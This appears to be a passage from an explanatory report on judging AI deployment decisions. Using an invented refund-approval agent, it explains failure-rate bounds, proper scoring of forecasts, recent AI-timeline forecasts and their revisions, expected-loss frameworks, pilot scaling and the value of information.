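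| Kind of request | Clean results | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| Fraudulent | 20 | about 14% |

The agent could therefore be approving one fraudulent request in seven. This hardly affects the overall success rate while fraud is rare, but fraud may become more common without human approval. With both failure rates at their upper limits, the agent would miss its 99% target if fraudulent requests exceeded about 6.5% of the total.

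To bring the limit for fraud down to 1%, the agent needs to handle about 300 fraudulent requests correctly. Experienced employees could write them, as long as the requests are realistic and really different from each other. In the meantime, the company could let the agent pay only the refunds that look most like the ordinary ones in its record. Something other than the agent should pick these out, such as a fixed rule based on refund size and customer history, because a request that fools the agent would probably look ordinary to it too.

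## Using forecasts before anyone knows whether they are right

The company can't learn from tests of the refund agent how much fraud it will face once employees stop approving payments. The agent should meet its 99% target as long as fraudulent requests stay below about 6.5% of the total. The managers have to use a forecast of whether fraud will stay below that level before anyone can check it. Governments have the same problem with forecasts about AI in general.

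People can judge a forecast before its outcome is known by asking whether the question is precise enough to score, how the forecaster did on similar questions, what reasoning and data the forecast rests on, and whether the forecaster updates it when new evidence comes in.

### Questions that somebody can score

The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with nine forecasts for the next twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this is the only one of the nine forecasts without a definition. At the end of 2027, some people will probably say that AGI has arrived and others that it hasn't, and nobody will be able to show who was right.

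Benaich does better than most commentators because he grades his forecasts in public. According to the State of AI Report, 33 of the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. But we can't infer much about his skill from a 48% hit rate unless we know how likely the events seemed beforehand, since that rate would be impressive for long shots but poor for near-certainties.

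Someone other than the forecaster can sometimes make a vague forecast testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" so that events could prove it false, and describes what would have to happen before it came true. Those intermediate steps can show that a forecast is failing long before its final date.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). One question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* objects that respondents had to pick one of the three even if they expected something else. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing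 LEAP*, FRI also revised its report after a reader found an error in how it had handled the question's framing. Anyone who relies on a survey should therefore read the question as the respondents saw it.

### How the Brier score works

Suppose two of the refund company's analysts forecast every week the probability that fraud will stay below 3% of requests. The first always says 0.9 and the second always says 0.6. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a week when fraud stays below 3%, the first analyst scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.16. In a week when it doesn't, the first scores 0.81 and the second scores 0.36.

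If the true probability is q and a forecaster says f, her average score will be:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

She can't change the first term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is smallest when f equals q, so she gets her best average score by reporting what she really thinks. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Some seemingly reasonable rules are not proper. If the company scored forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, an analyst who believed the probability was 0.7 would average 0.42 by saying so, but only 0.30 by saying 1. The company would reward her for exaggerating. With the Brier score, she averages 0.21 if she is honest and 0.30 if she exaggerates.

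Because of the first term, forecasters who answer easy questions get better scores than equally skilled forecasters who answer hard ones. Comparisons are therefore fair only when people answer the same questions. Someone who says 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25. FRI has introduced a scale that is easier to read, the Brier Index, on which always guessing 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the new scale leaves the rankings unchanged.

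The score rewards calibration, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, just as it doesn't make an AI agent's stated confidence useful. Calibration is also hard to check on a short record. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, anywhere from 12 to 20 of them could easily happen.

### How many questions it takes

The first analyst gains 0.15 on the second in a good week and loses 0.45 in a bad one. If q is the true probability of a good week, her average advantage is 0.15q − 0.45(1 − q), or 0.6q − 0.45. Her greater confidence therefore improves her average score only if q is above 0.75.

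If q is 0.9, the first analyst's average advantage is 0.09 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.18/√n. The expected gap reaches two standard errors, the usual rough test for ruling out luck, after 16 questions. If q is 0.8, she is still the better forecaster, but her advantage shrinks to 0.03 and the same test takes 256 questions.

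Comparing forecasters on rare events takes far more questions. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance and another correctly gives it 1 in 100, the same test needs almost 2,000 independent questions of that kind to tell them apart. This tenfold difference could easily change what a decision-maker should do, but it hardly affects the Brier score.

These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Questions about AI usually aren't, because a person who underestimates the general pace of progress will guess too low on most benchmarks. If the correlation between questions is ρ, then n questions provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 16 questions provide as much evidence as 4 independent ones, and no number of questions can provide more than 5 would. The question many people care about most, when general AI will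 arrive, resolves only once.

### How recent AI forecasts fared

Most of the recent forecasts of AI capabilities predicted slower progress than actually occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts by several groups, including his own as a LEAP panelist, with what happened. The first row of the table below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the other rows come from Todd.

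| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming problems) in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% on one set of problems |
| Score on FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
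| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

For the programming benchmark, Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025 instead of 33%. The forecast was too low either way, but how far off it was depends on the measurement, which is another reason to fix the details of a question in advance. The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts.

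Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. These results are good reason to doubt the panel's medians on benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about forecasts in general, because many of the misses have the same cause, which is that progress sped up in 2024. Todd says that many of his own early forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

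The best-known forecast that erred in the other direction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, automated programming would arrive 32 months after publication instead of 21, in late 2027. In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

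The 65% figure depends on judgements about which predictions to count and how to average them. It is an average over categories of prediction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and that the median is 84%. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centers, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the forecasters replied that company revenue, another sign of real-world usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. The August estimate also left out some older predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't simply mean that progress got faster.

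The forecasters graded their own work in both cases, which gave them an incentive to be generous. But they published their misses, such as their forecast of a Chinese national AI project, which does not seem to have happened. Few other groups have made such detailed forecasts about AI, so outsiders have little to compare these forecasts with.

### Checking the reasoning

When a forecast has no long record behind it, its reasoning and data matter more. The AI Futures Project's August forecast is a good one to examine, because its simplest version has only three inputs. It estimates when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, a milestone called Automated Coder. If AI currently makes programmers u times as fast, the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of U, and the quantity "speed-up minus 1" doubles every d months, the time remaining is:

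d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which means the spring of 2028. The other figures in the table below come from evidence that the group itself discusses:

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Months until the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | 21 |
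| 2 | 3.6 months (from Anthropic staff surveys) | 15 |
| 4 (from a survey of Anthropic staff) | 5 months | 13 |
| 1.04 (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | 44 |

The answer depends heavily on how much faster AI makes programmers today, which nobody has measured well. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thought its own estimates of the speedup were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study.

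Kokotajlo was encouraged that two other methods, based on revenue and on METR's time horizons, gave similar dates. This agreement provides some support, but less than three independent forecasts would, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Those people admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

### Whether a forecast moves with the evidence

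The same group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published *AI 2027*, its members considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers.

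A forecaster who never changes her forecast is ignoring the evidence, though critics sometimes treat revisions as a sign that forecasters don't know what they are doing. But she shouldn't be able to predict her own revisions. If she expects to say 0.7 next month, she already has reason to say 0.7 today.

A forecaster can also change her probability too much. If she is well calibrated and starts at p, the squares of all her changes, including the last one when the answer becomes known, add up on average to p(1 − p). If she starts at 0.5, her total should therefore be about 0.25. If she moves up or down by 0.2 every month for a year, her total is already 0.48, and she is probably overreacting to news. A single question can exceed the average by chance, so this test also works best over many questions.

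The November change followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

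If the estimate is right, their model had been badly wrong, and a large change was reasonable. But outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the key data as proprietary. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

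In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but should have made a large part of the change months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own acceleration. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks, whereas real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that, from June to October, the length of tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. His data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe. Until more data are public, a careful reader should move her forecast earlier, but by less than Lifland and colleagues did.

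### From next month to the next decade

People who forecast short-range questions well have shown that they use evidence carefully and know roughly how much they don't know. Their record is much weaker evidence that their long-range forecasts are right.

Tests in the first year may barely distinguish two forecasts that differ greatly later. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI's capacity to do long tasks doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every five. After six months their predictions differ by only 23%, which could easily be measurement error. After three years the first predicts growth by a factor of 512 and the second by a factor of 147. A steady trend can also stop for reasons that neither forecaster has had to consider, such as a shortage of chips.

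Direct evidence is scarce. Only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, have resolved. Good Judgment notes that most of those had the shortest time horizons, though it has an interest in pointing this out because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. AI systems have since become very good at short-term questions. Two systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

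Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still have to find out how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. About a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse when FRI tested them on conditional questions, which concern what will happen if something else happens first. Decision-makers mostly need answers to questions like these. The refund company, for example, wants to know how much fraud there will be if it removes human approval.

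Choosing the right expert would still leave much of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What the current forecasts disagree about

Published dates for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050, but they often refer to different things:

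| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus (a forecasting website), July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
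| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals at most non-physical work | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Even the two medians from the Metaculus website are four years apart. AI Impacts' respondents were answering yet another question when they gave 2054 for a famous mathematical problem. LEAP's demanding definition, as Lee summarizes it, requires AI to do better than a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost.

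The type of average matters too. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. *AI 2027* later added a note explaining this distinction, which many readers had missed.

Different conditions can hide further differences between forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median of 2050 only for the case in which AGI arrives this century, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying 50% by 80% suggests a probability of about 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median is later, though the calculation is rough because medians don't combine exactly. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a forecaster gives a milestone a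 60% chance in 2027 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, her overall forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

These differences don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Automating all white-collar work is at least roughly as high a bar as LEAP's definition of AGI, so a 35–65% chance of the former before 2028 can't be reconciled with about a 40% chance of the latter by 2050. The LEAP panelists answered before METR's November report, and some may have changed their minds since. Most of the remaining gap is probably a real disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development.

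### When a forecast matters to a decision

People don't always need to know who is right before they act. A forecast matters to a decision only if the best action differs across the forecast's plausible values.

Suppose the biosecurity official is deciding whether to start a three-year project to build a national system for screening synthetic DNA orders. If he starts now, in January 2027, the system will be ready in January 2030. If he waits a year for better designs, it will be ready in January 2031. Starting now therefore adds one year of protection, from January 2030 to January 2031.

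Assume that a year of screening prevents $100 million of expected harm if AI can by then help novices make dangerous pathogens, and none if it can't. If starting early adds $10 million to the cost, the official should start now when the probability that such AI exists by 2030 is above 10/100, or 0.1. This is the evidence threshold again, applied to a forecast. One of his advisers puts the probability at 0.2 and another at 0.6:

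| Extra cost of starting now | Switching point | Best action at 0.2 | Best action at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1 | Start | Start |
| $40 million | 0.4 | Wait | Start |
| $80 million | 0.8 | Wait | Wait |

The advisers' disagreement about timelines affects the official's decision only if the extra cost is between $20 million and $60 million. Outside that range, the official can decide without resolving it.

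A recent debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), had much the same result. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case. They could still disagree about expensive measures, such as an immediate pause, because the probability that would justify them may lie between the two forecasts.

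The official has to forecast the right event and shouldn't simply use a date for AGI, because AI could help novices make pathogens long before it can do every white-collar job. He also has to allow for mistakes in the forecasters' models when he decides which values are plausible. The AI Futures Project gave a less than 4% chance to the acceleration that METR later reported, and Kokotajlo's expected dates have moved by years within one year.

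The calculation also assumes that harm continues every year once the capability exists. If the danger were a single disaster soon after the capability arrived, starting now would help only if the capability arrived during 2030. An adviser who was sure it would arrive in 2027 would then have no reason to recommend the system, and the official would need something he could put in place within months. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a good plan should neither assume there is plenty of time nor fail if the crucial events come later than 2027.

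The refund company can apply the same test. Suppose its decision about the agent now depends only on whether fraud will stay below 6.5% of requests. The first analyst again puts the probability at 0.9 and the second at 0.6. The threshold for going ahead is 0.86, so their disagreement matters, and 16 weeks of scored forecasts might not settle it, because customers could behave differently once employees stop approving payments. But if the company can detect trouble within weeks and switch the agent off, the threshold is only 0.33. Both forecasts are well above that, so the managers can go ahead without deciding which analyst to believe.

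## Weighing costs, benefits and the value of a trial

The refund company's threshold depends on two figures, a gain of $100,000 if the agent is dependable and a loss of $600,000 if it isn't. The managers have taken both for granted so far. To check the figures, they have to find out what handling refunds costs today, what it would cost with the agent, and how much of the promised saving the company would actually get.

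### Comparing the agent with the alternatives

The table in the first section gave human approval a value of 0, but that is only a starting point. Employees cost money and make mistakes. Suppose the company handles 100,000 requests a year, pays 130 in wages for approvals, and loses 70 because employees sometimes pay false claims or refuse honest ones. The full yearly costs might be:

| | Wages | Cost of errors | Total | Compared with today |
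|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees approve every refund | 130 | 70 | 200 | 0 |
| A dependable agent works alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | +100 |
| An undependable agent works alone | 0 | 800 | 800 | −600 |

Even a dependable agent's mistakes cost more than the employees' do, yet the company is better off with it. If the managers ignored the employees' mistakes, the present arrangement would seem to cost only 130. The apparent gain would shrink to 30, the apparent loss would grow to 670, and the evidence threshold would rise from 0.86 to 0.96. The managers would then reject the agent because they had compared it with a perfect employee. The company should therefore measure the agent's errors and the employees' errors in the same way, for instance by having a second team check decisions without knowing who made them.

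People can also exaggerate what is at risk. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes the total money an activity handles from the extra loss a system causes, which is the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated baseline. A company that pays $10 million a year in refunds does not risk $10 million by changing who approves them. The extra loss is negative if the system prevents more harm than it causes.

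The best alternative to the agent may not be the present process. Suppose a fixed rule that automatically pays small refunds to long-standing customers would cut the total cost from 200 to 150. The company could be almost sure of gaining 50 from the rule but expects to gain only 30 from the agent, so the agent would be the wrong choice even though it improves on the present process.

### The three parts of expected loss

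To estimate the cost of errors, Srivastava divides the expected loss per request into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F) is the probability that a failure causes harm once the safeguards have acted, and E[S | H, F] is the average severity of that harm. An undependable refund agent might fail on 5% of requests. If 80% of those failures cause harm, at an average cost of $200, the yearly loss on 100,000 requests is 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $800,000, as in the table. For a dependable agent that fails on 0.625% of requests, the yearly loss is $100,000.

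Halving any of the factors halves the loss, so the company should start with whichever is cheapest to reduce. Suppose an automatic check in the payment software costs 20 a year and cuts the share of failures that cause harm from 80% to 20%. Errors would then cost 25 with a dependable agent and 200 with an undependable one. Compared with today, the company would gain 155 or lose 20, and the threshold would fall to 20/175, or about 0.11. Whether the agent was dependable would matter much less, even though the agent itself would be no better. Srivastava and Sah (2026) give an earlier version of this breakdown in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They think organizations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but they offer no data to show it.

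Each factor needs its own evidence:

| Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Probability of failure | Tests on requests that match real use |
| Probability that a failure causes harm | Planted failures, to see how many get past the safeguards |
| Severity | Records of what past errors cost after any recovery |

Because a clean record is weak evidence about safeguards, the company has to plant wrong payments among real ones, at a normal workload, and count how many the safeguards miss. It also has to plant enough of them to give a reasonably precise estimate. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, 12 of 40 planted failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, which suggests that the safeguard lets through only 4% as much harm. But a cautious comparison, which uses the low end of the plausible range for the first rate and the high end for the second, supports only the claim that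 it lets through at most 41% as much.

A safeguard with several steps can be weaker than it sounds. If monitoring detects 90% of failures, employees respond in time to 80% of the alerts, and they contain the damage in 80% of those cases, the safeguard prevents only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, of the harm.

The factors can also affect each other. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate does not depend on how much a company automates, but the refund company may attract more fraud once employees stop approving payments. If a safeguard stops mostly small errors, the average severity of the remaining errors rises even though the total loss falls.

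### Harm without failure

Srivastava and Sah also assume that harm occurs only when the system fails. The later framework drops this assumption, because a system can cause harm while working as intended. Suppose employees used to waive the 30-day limit on refunds for customers who had been in the hospital. The agent applies the limit to everyone, as the written policy requires. Tests will count these refusals as correct, so the company will learn about the harm only if it looks at what happens to the customers who were refused.

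People can also misuse a system that works as designed. The expected loss is then the probability that someone tries, times the probability that the attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. Estimates of how likely someone is to try go out of date quickly, because people try more often when they hear that others have succeeded.

### Rare, severe losses

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before anyone stopped the software, and nearly exhausted its capital. It was losing almost $10 million a minute, so a control that halted trading after five minutes might have limited the loss to about $50 million. Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate their formula and calculate a 98% chance of failure from it. That figure deserves no weight, because a single loss can't show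 how likely the loss was.

An average can hide this kind of risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes the refund agent approve every request, costing the company $2 million before anybody notices. This adds only $20,000 to the expected annual loss, so relying on the agent still has a positive expected value of $10,000. But if the company has only $1.5 million in reserve, it is accepting a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year for that average gain.

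Srivastava therefore recommends reporting a "stressed loss" alongside the expected loss. The company describes severe but plausible events, including ones in which its monitoring also fails, and asks whether it could survive them, without needing to know their probability. A company with good data on past losses can also calculate its average loss in, say, the worst 1% of years, but few companies have enough experience with AI agents to do this credibly.

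### Prohibitions and prices

Srivastava treats some harms as prohibited, whatever the business benefit, and declines to put a monetary value on harms such as a loss of dignity. Srivastava admits that this makes the harms of a decision harder to add up.

There is a good case for putting a price on such harms anyway. People's choices already imply prices. If the refund company gives up $50,000 a year to prevent ten false accusations of fraud, it acts as if each one costs at least $5,000. If it then refuses to spend $1,000 to prevent a similar accusation elsewhere, it could protect more customers by moving money from the first use to the second. A harm without a price is also easy to leave out of a spreadsheet. And prohibiting a harm doesn't help the company choose when every option involves some of it, as when employees also make false accusations.

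The main argument against pricing a harm is that it treats the harm as something the company may buy, although the victim never agreed to sell. Prices based on what people would pay to avoid a harm also give more weight to the rich, who can pay more. And when reasonable estimates run from $100 to $100,000, whoever chooses the figure effectively makes the decision.

Pricing works best for harms that money can mostly repair, such as a late refund, while prohibitions work best for acts that a company can avoid altogether. The refund company can forbid its agent to accuse anyone and have it pass suspicious cases to an employee. The company can then calculate the cost in wages without having to put a price on an accusation. A prohibition on an outcome, such as "no customer ever loses money unfairly", is harder to apply because the company still has to decide how much evidence of compliance is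 enough.

### Checking the benefits

Companies often examine a system's risks closely but accept its promised savings without much question. Software development shows why the savings need checking too. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

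Developers who used the full range of tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

The 180% and 30% figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents because those agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, still far more than 30%.

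Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. If x is the amount of code and h is the human effort that follows, and both have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), output is:

(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

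The amount of code and the human effort both start at 1. If AI triples the amount of code and the human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%.

A 30% increase in releases could easily be worth the price of a subscription, so the study doesn't show that AI coding tools are a bad investment. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and their data leave out much of the software that companies write for their own use. They also can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet. Still, a company that measured its benefit from the tools by counting commits would probably overestimate it by a lot.

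The refund company could make the same mistake by counting every hour of approval work as a saving. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) notes that organizations often can't see whether AI creates value or just moves work to another part of the process. If customers of the unsupervised agent complain more, and handling the complaints takes employee time worth 40, the gain from a dependable agent falls from 100 to 60. Even if the loss from an undependable agent stays at 600, the expected result is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 600 = −6. The company should keep human approval unless the gain from a dependable agent is at least 67.

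### When a pilot passes but the full system fails

Costs and benefits can also change when a company expands a system. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) works through an invented refund system in which 1% of requests are unsafe attempts, such as fraud. Each attempt that gets through costs the company $200, and the company tolerates an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Its employees can review a random sample of up to 600 cases a day, and they catch 85% of the unsafe attempts they review.

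| | Pilot | Proposed expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 300 | 1,644 |
| Expected yearly loss with no safeguard | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Share of unsafe attempts the company must stop | 0% | 75% |
| Share that review stops | 85% | 31% |
| Expected yearly loss with review | $32,850 | $827,820 |

After the expansion, the company must stop about 75% of the unsafe attempts (1 − 300,000/1,200,120). The reviewers can see only 600 of the 1,644 cases, so they stop about 31% (0.85 × 600/1,644). The pilot would have stayed within the tolerated loss even if the reviewers had caught nothing, so its success doesn't show that review is good enough for the expansion. With this many reviewers, the company can take on about 920 cases a day and stay within the tolerated loss. For 1,644 cases, it would need 1,451 reviews a day.

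The share of unsafe attempts could also rise. In a separate example, Srivastava considers someone who gains 2 from undetected fraud, loses 3 if caught, and gets 0.3 by being honest. Fraud has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of detection is below (2 − 0.3)/(2 + 3), or 34%. If employees audit a random 600 cases a day, that person would be honest during the pilot but commit fraud after the expansion, when the chance of detection falls below 34%.

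Hiring more reviewers would be a poor solution. Each review costs $1.80 and wastes half of the $4 the system saves on a case, but prevents an average loss of only 0.01 × 0.85 × $200 = $1.70. Automatic checks that send doubtful cases to an employee would be much better, making the expansion worth about $2.01 million a year, compared with $740,000 with random review. But the expected loss would be $333,033, which is 11% too high. Limiting the system to 1,400 cases a day would reduce the loss to $283,605 and the value to $1.71 million.

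Srivastava does not treat the extra value as a reason to accept the extra loss. The company would therefore give up almost $300,000 a year to reduce its expected loss by about $50,000. This makes sense only if the limit protects against something the calculation leaves out, such as a much larger loss in a bad year or harm to other people. Otherwise the company should reconsider the limit.

The comparison may also understate the AI system's value. Srivastava counts all the remaining loss against the system, but employees who checked every request and missed 15% of the unsafe ones would still allow losses of about $180,000 a year at the larger volume. Unless the $4 saving already accounts for that loss, every version of the system is worth more than estimated.

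Both of Srivastava's frameworks are preprints that nobody has validated in the field, and the figures are synthetic. The results also depend on the inputs, since the automatic checks are good enough at 1,644 cases a day if each successful attempt costs $100 instead of $200. The example is most useful for its method, which is to calculate what a safeguard must achieve at the proposed scale before trusting results from a smaller one.

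### What a trial is worth

A company that is unsure about a system can often pay to learn more before it decides. The value of that information is how much it raises the company's expected payoff. Suppose the refund company has neither the fixed rule nor the automatic check, so the original figures apply and relying on the agent now is worth 30. If the managers could first find out for certain whether the agent is dependable, they would use it if it was and keep human approval if it wasn't. That would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, so perfect information is worth 90 − 30 = 60.

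No real trial is perfect. Suppose one catches 80% of undependable agents and wrongly fails 5% of dependable ones. If the company uses the agent only when it passes, the expected result is:

0.9 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 600 = 73.5

The trial is therefore worth 73.5 − 30 = 43.5, and the company should run it if it costs less than that. The trial has value even though the managers' probability of 0.9 is already above the threshold of 0.86, because it cuts the chance of using an undependable agent from 10% to 2%.

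Like a forecast, a trial matters only if its result could change the decision. If the agent fails this trial, the probability that it is dependable drops to 0.36, so the managers would keep human approval. If the trial instead caught only 20% of undependable agents and wrongly failed 15% of dependable ones, the probability after a failure would be 0.87. That is still above the threshold, so the managers would use the agent whatever the result, and the trial would waste money.

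The value of the more accurate trial also depends on what the managers believe beforehand:

| Probability that the agent is dependable | Best result without the trial | Best result with the trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 0 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 73.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.99 | 93 | 93 | 0 |

The trial is most valuable when the managers are close to the threshold. At 0.50, they wouldn't use the agent even if it passed, and at 0.99 they would use it even if it failed.

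The value of perfect information is easier to calculate than the value of a real trial, and it sets an upper limit on what any trial is worth. The managers can reject any trial that costs more than 60 without working out how accurate it would be. But a real trial can be worth far less than the limit. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, perfect information is worth about $1.14 million and a test with 59 planted attempts is worth about $365,000.

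The design of the trial also affects what the company learns. If the agent makes decisions while employees still control the payments, the company will learn about the agent's errors but not how much money the agent would save.

### The cost of delay and the value of waiting

The company loses the benefits of the agent while the trial runs. Suppose the company's figures cover a year, gains and losses build up evenly, and the trial takes a tenth of the year. The company then gets only nine-tenths of the 73.5, or about 66, and the value of the trial falls from 43.5 to about 36. A delay of about seven months would make the trial worthless.

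Waiting is worth more when a step is hard to reverse. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that people could clear for farmland. They know what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth. If they clear it now, they can't get it back, but if they wait, they can learn more and still do either. A standard comparison of clearing the forest now with preserving it forever leaves out the option of waiting. Economists call the extra value of waiting and learning the quasi-option value.

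The refund company's decision is hard to reverse if it dismisses the employees who approve refunds. If it kept some of them, it might be able to catch an undependable agent within weeks and limit the loss to 50 instead of 600:

| | Loss of 600 (hard to reverse) | Loss of 50 (easy to reverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the agent now | 30 | 85 |
| Find out for certain first, with no delay | 90 | 90 |
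| Find out for certain first, after a tenth of the year | 81 | 81 |

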